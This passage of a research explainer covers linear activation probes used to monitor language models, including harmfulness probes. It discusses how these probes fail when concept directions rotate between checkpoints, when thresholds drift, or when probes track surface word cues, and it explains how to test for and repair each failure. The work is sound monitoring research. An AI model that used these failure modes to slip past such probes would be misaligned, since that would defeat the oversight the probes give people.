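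When a concept direction has turned, comparing the old probe with a fresh one is informative only if there are enough labels to fit the fresh one properly. Suppose the activations have 4,096 dimensions with equal noise in each, and the class means are three standard deviations apart. A fresh difference-of-means probe fitted on 50 examples per class would be about 77 degrees from the true direction and have an AUROC of 0.69. An old probe that is 60 degrees off would still score 0.86, and the fresh probe would need about 300 examples per class to match it. Fewer examples may be enough in real models, but someone with a small labelled set could easily replace a usable probe with a worse one.

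Fitting a Procrustes map requires no concept labels, so it's worth trying before refitting the probe. If the map doesn't restore the old probe's AUROC, finding the new direction requires labelled examples.

AUROC can't detect a shifted threshold, and neither can a small test set. At a target false positive rate of 1%, a probe should flag an average of half a prompt out of 50 harmless ones. If the true rate rises to 5%, the expected number is two or three, which could easily be chance. With 2,000 harmless prompts, the expected number rises from 20 to 100. Harmless prompts are usually easy to collect, and the same ones can be used to set the new threshold.

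**Surface cues.** A probe can fail this way even if the model isn't trained between the fit and the test. Laubrock fitted authorship probes to newspaper articles and applied them to short chat messages in the same models. For the Gemma 3 models, the median d′ at the last position was −0.46, or an AUROC of about 0.37, so the probes tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than AI ones. AI writing had different markers in the news articles than in the chats. Classifiers that only counted words did at least as well as the probes on the original data, which suggested that the probes might not have found anything deeper than word counts.

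A probe that relies on surface cues can also transfer well between checkpoints, because the model may represent ordinary vocabulary stably. In Olmo 3, harmfulness directions separated the original prompts even in the randomly initialised model. The test set therefore needs examples where the cue and the concept disagree. Tsatsos used safe prompts that contain alarming words, and the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. Repairing a probe that fails this kind of test requires training it on such examples too.

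Several of these failures can happen together. It makes sense to check first whether the probe relies on surface cues, since realigning a probe that detects the wrong thing preserves the mistake. AUROC then shows whether the probe still ranks examples correctly, and a large set of harmless prompts shows whether its threshold still works.

### What a stage detector adds

When a concept already has a labelled test set, testing the probe again is a simpler and more reliable way to tell whether it still works than using measures such as the LLC, which can date a stage of training without labels. If the classes are three noise units apart, a 60-degree turn in the concept direction would lower the probe's AUROC from 0.98 to about 0.86. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the standard error near 0.86 is about 0.04, which is small enough to detect that fall. The test needs only 100 short runs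 of the model, far less compute than LLC estimates.

A stage detector can also miss a change in a concept's direction. A shared rotation doesn't change the LLC, and slow drift can add up to a large angle without any stage boundary. Conversely, a real boundary may leave a particular concept's direction unchanged.

The detector is more useful when new labels take a lot of compute to produce. Labels for whether a prompt is harmful can be reused across checkpoints, but labels for whether a model will answer a question correctly have to be remade because the model's answers can change. For the base Olmo 3 model, Liu and colleagues needed 0.78 hours to evaluate a checkpoint by generating answers and 0.05 hours with a probe. For the reasoning version, the probe was about 232 times faster. Detecting a stage boundary could help researchers decide when another full evaluation is worth the compute.

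It can also suggest when the test set is out of date. As in the toy autoencoder, an old probe may start to respond to a newly learned concept that none of the old test examples contain. Adding new, varied text to the test set after a boundary may be worthwhile even if the old score hasn't changed.

Researchers studying the transitions can run a detector during training to see when to save more checkpoints. Without the extra checkpoints, comparing frozen and refitted probes later can show that a direction turned, but not how quickly.
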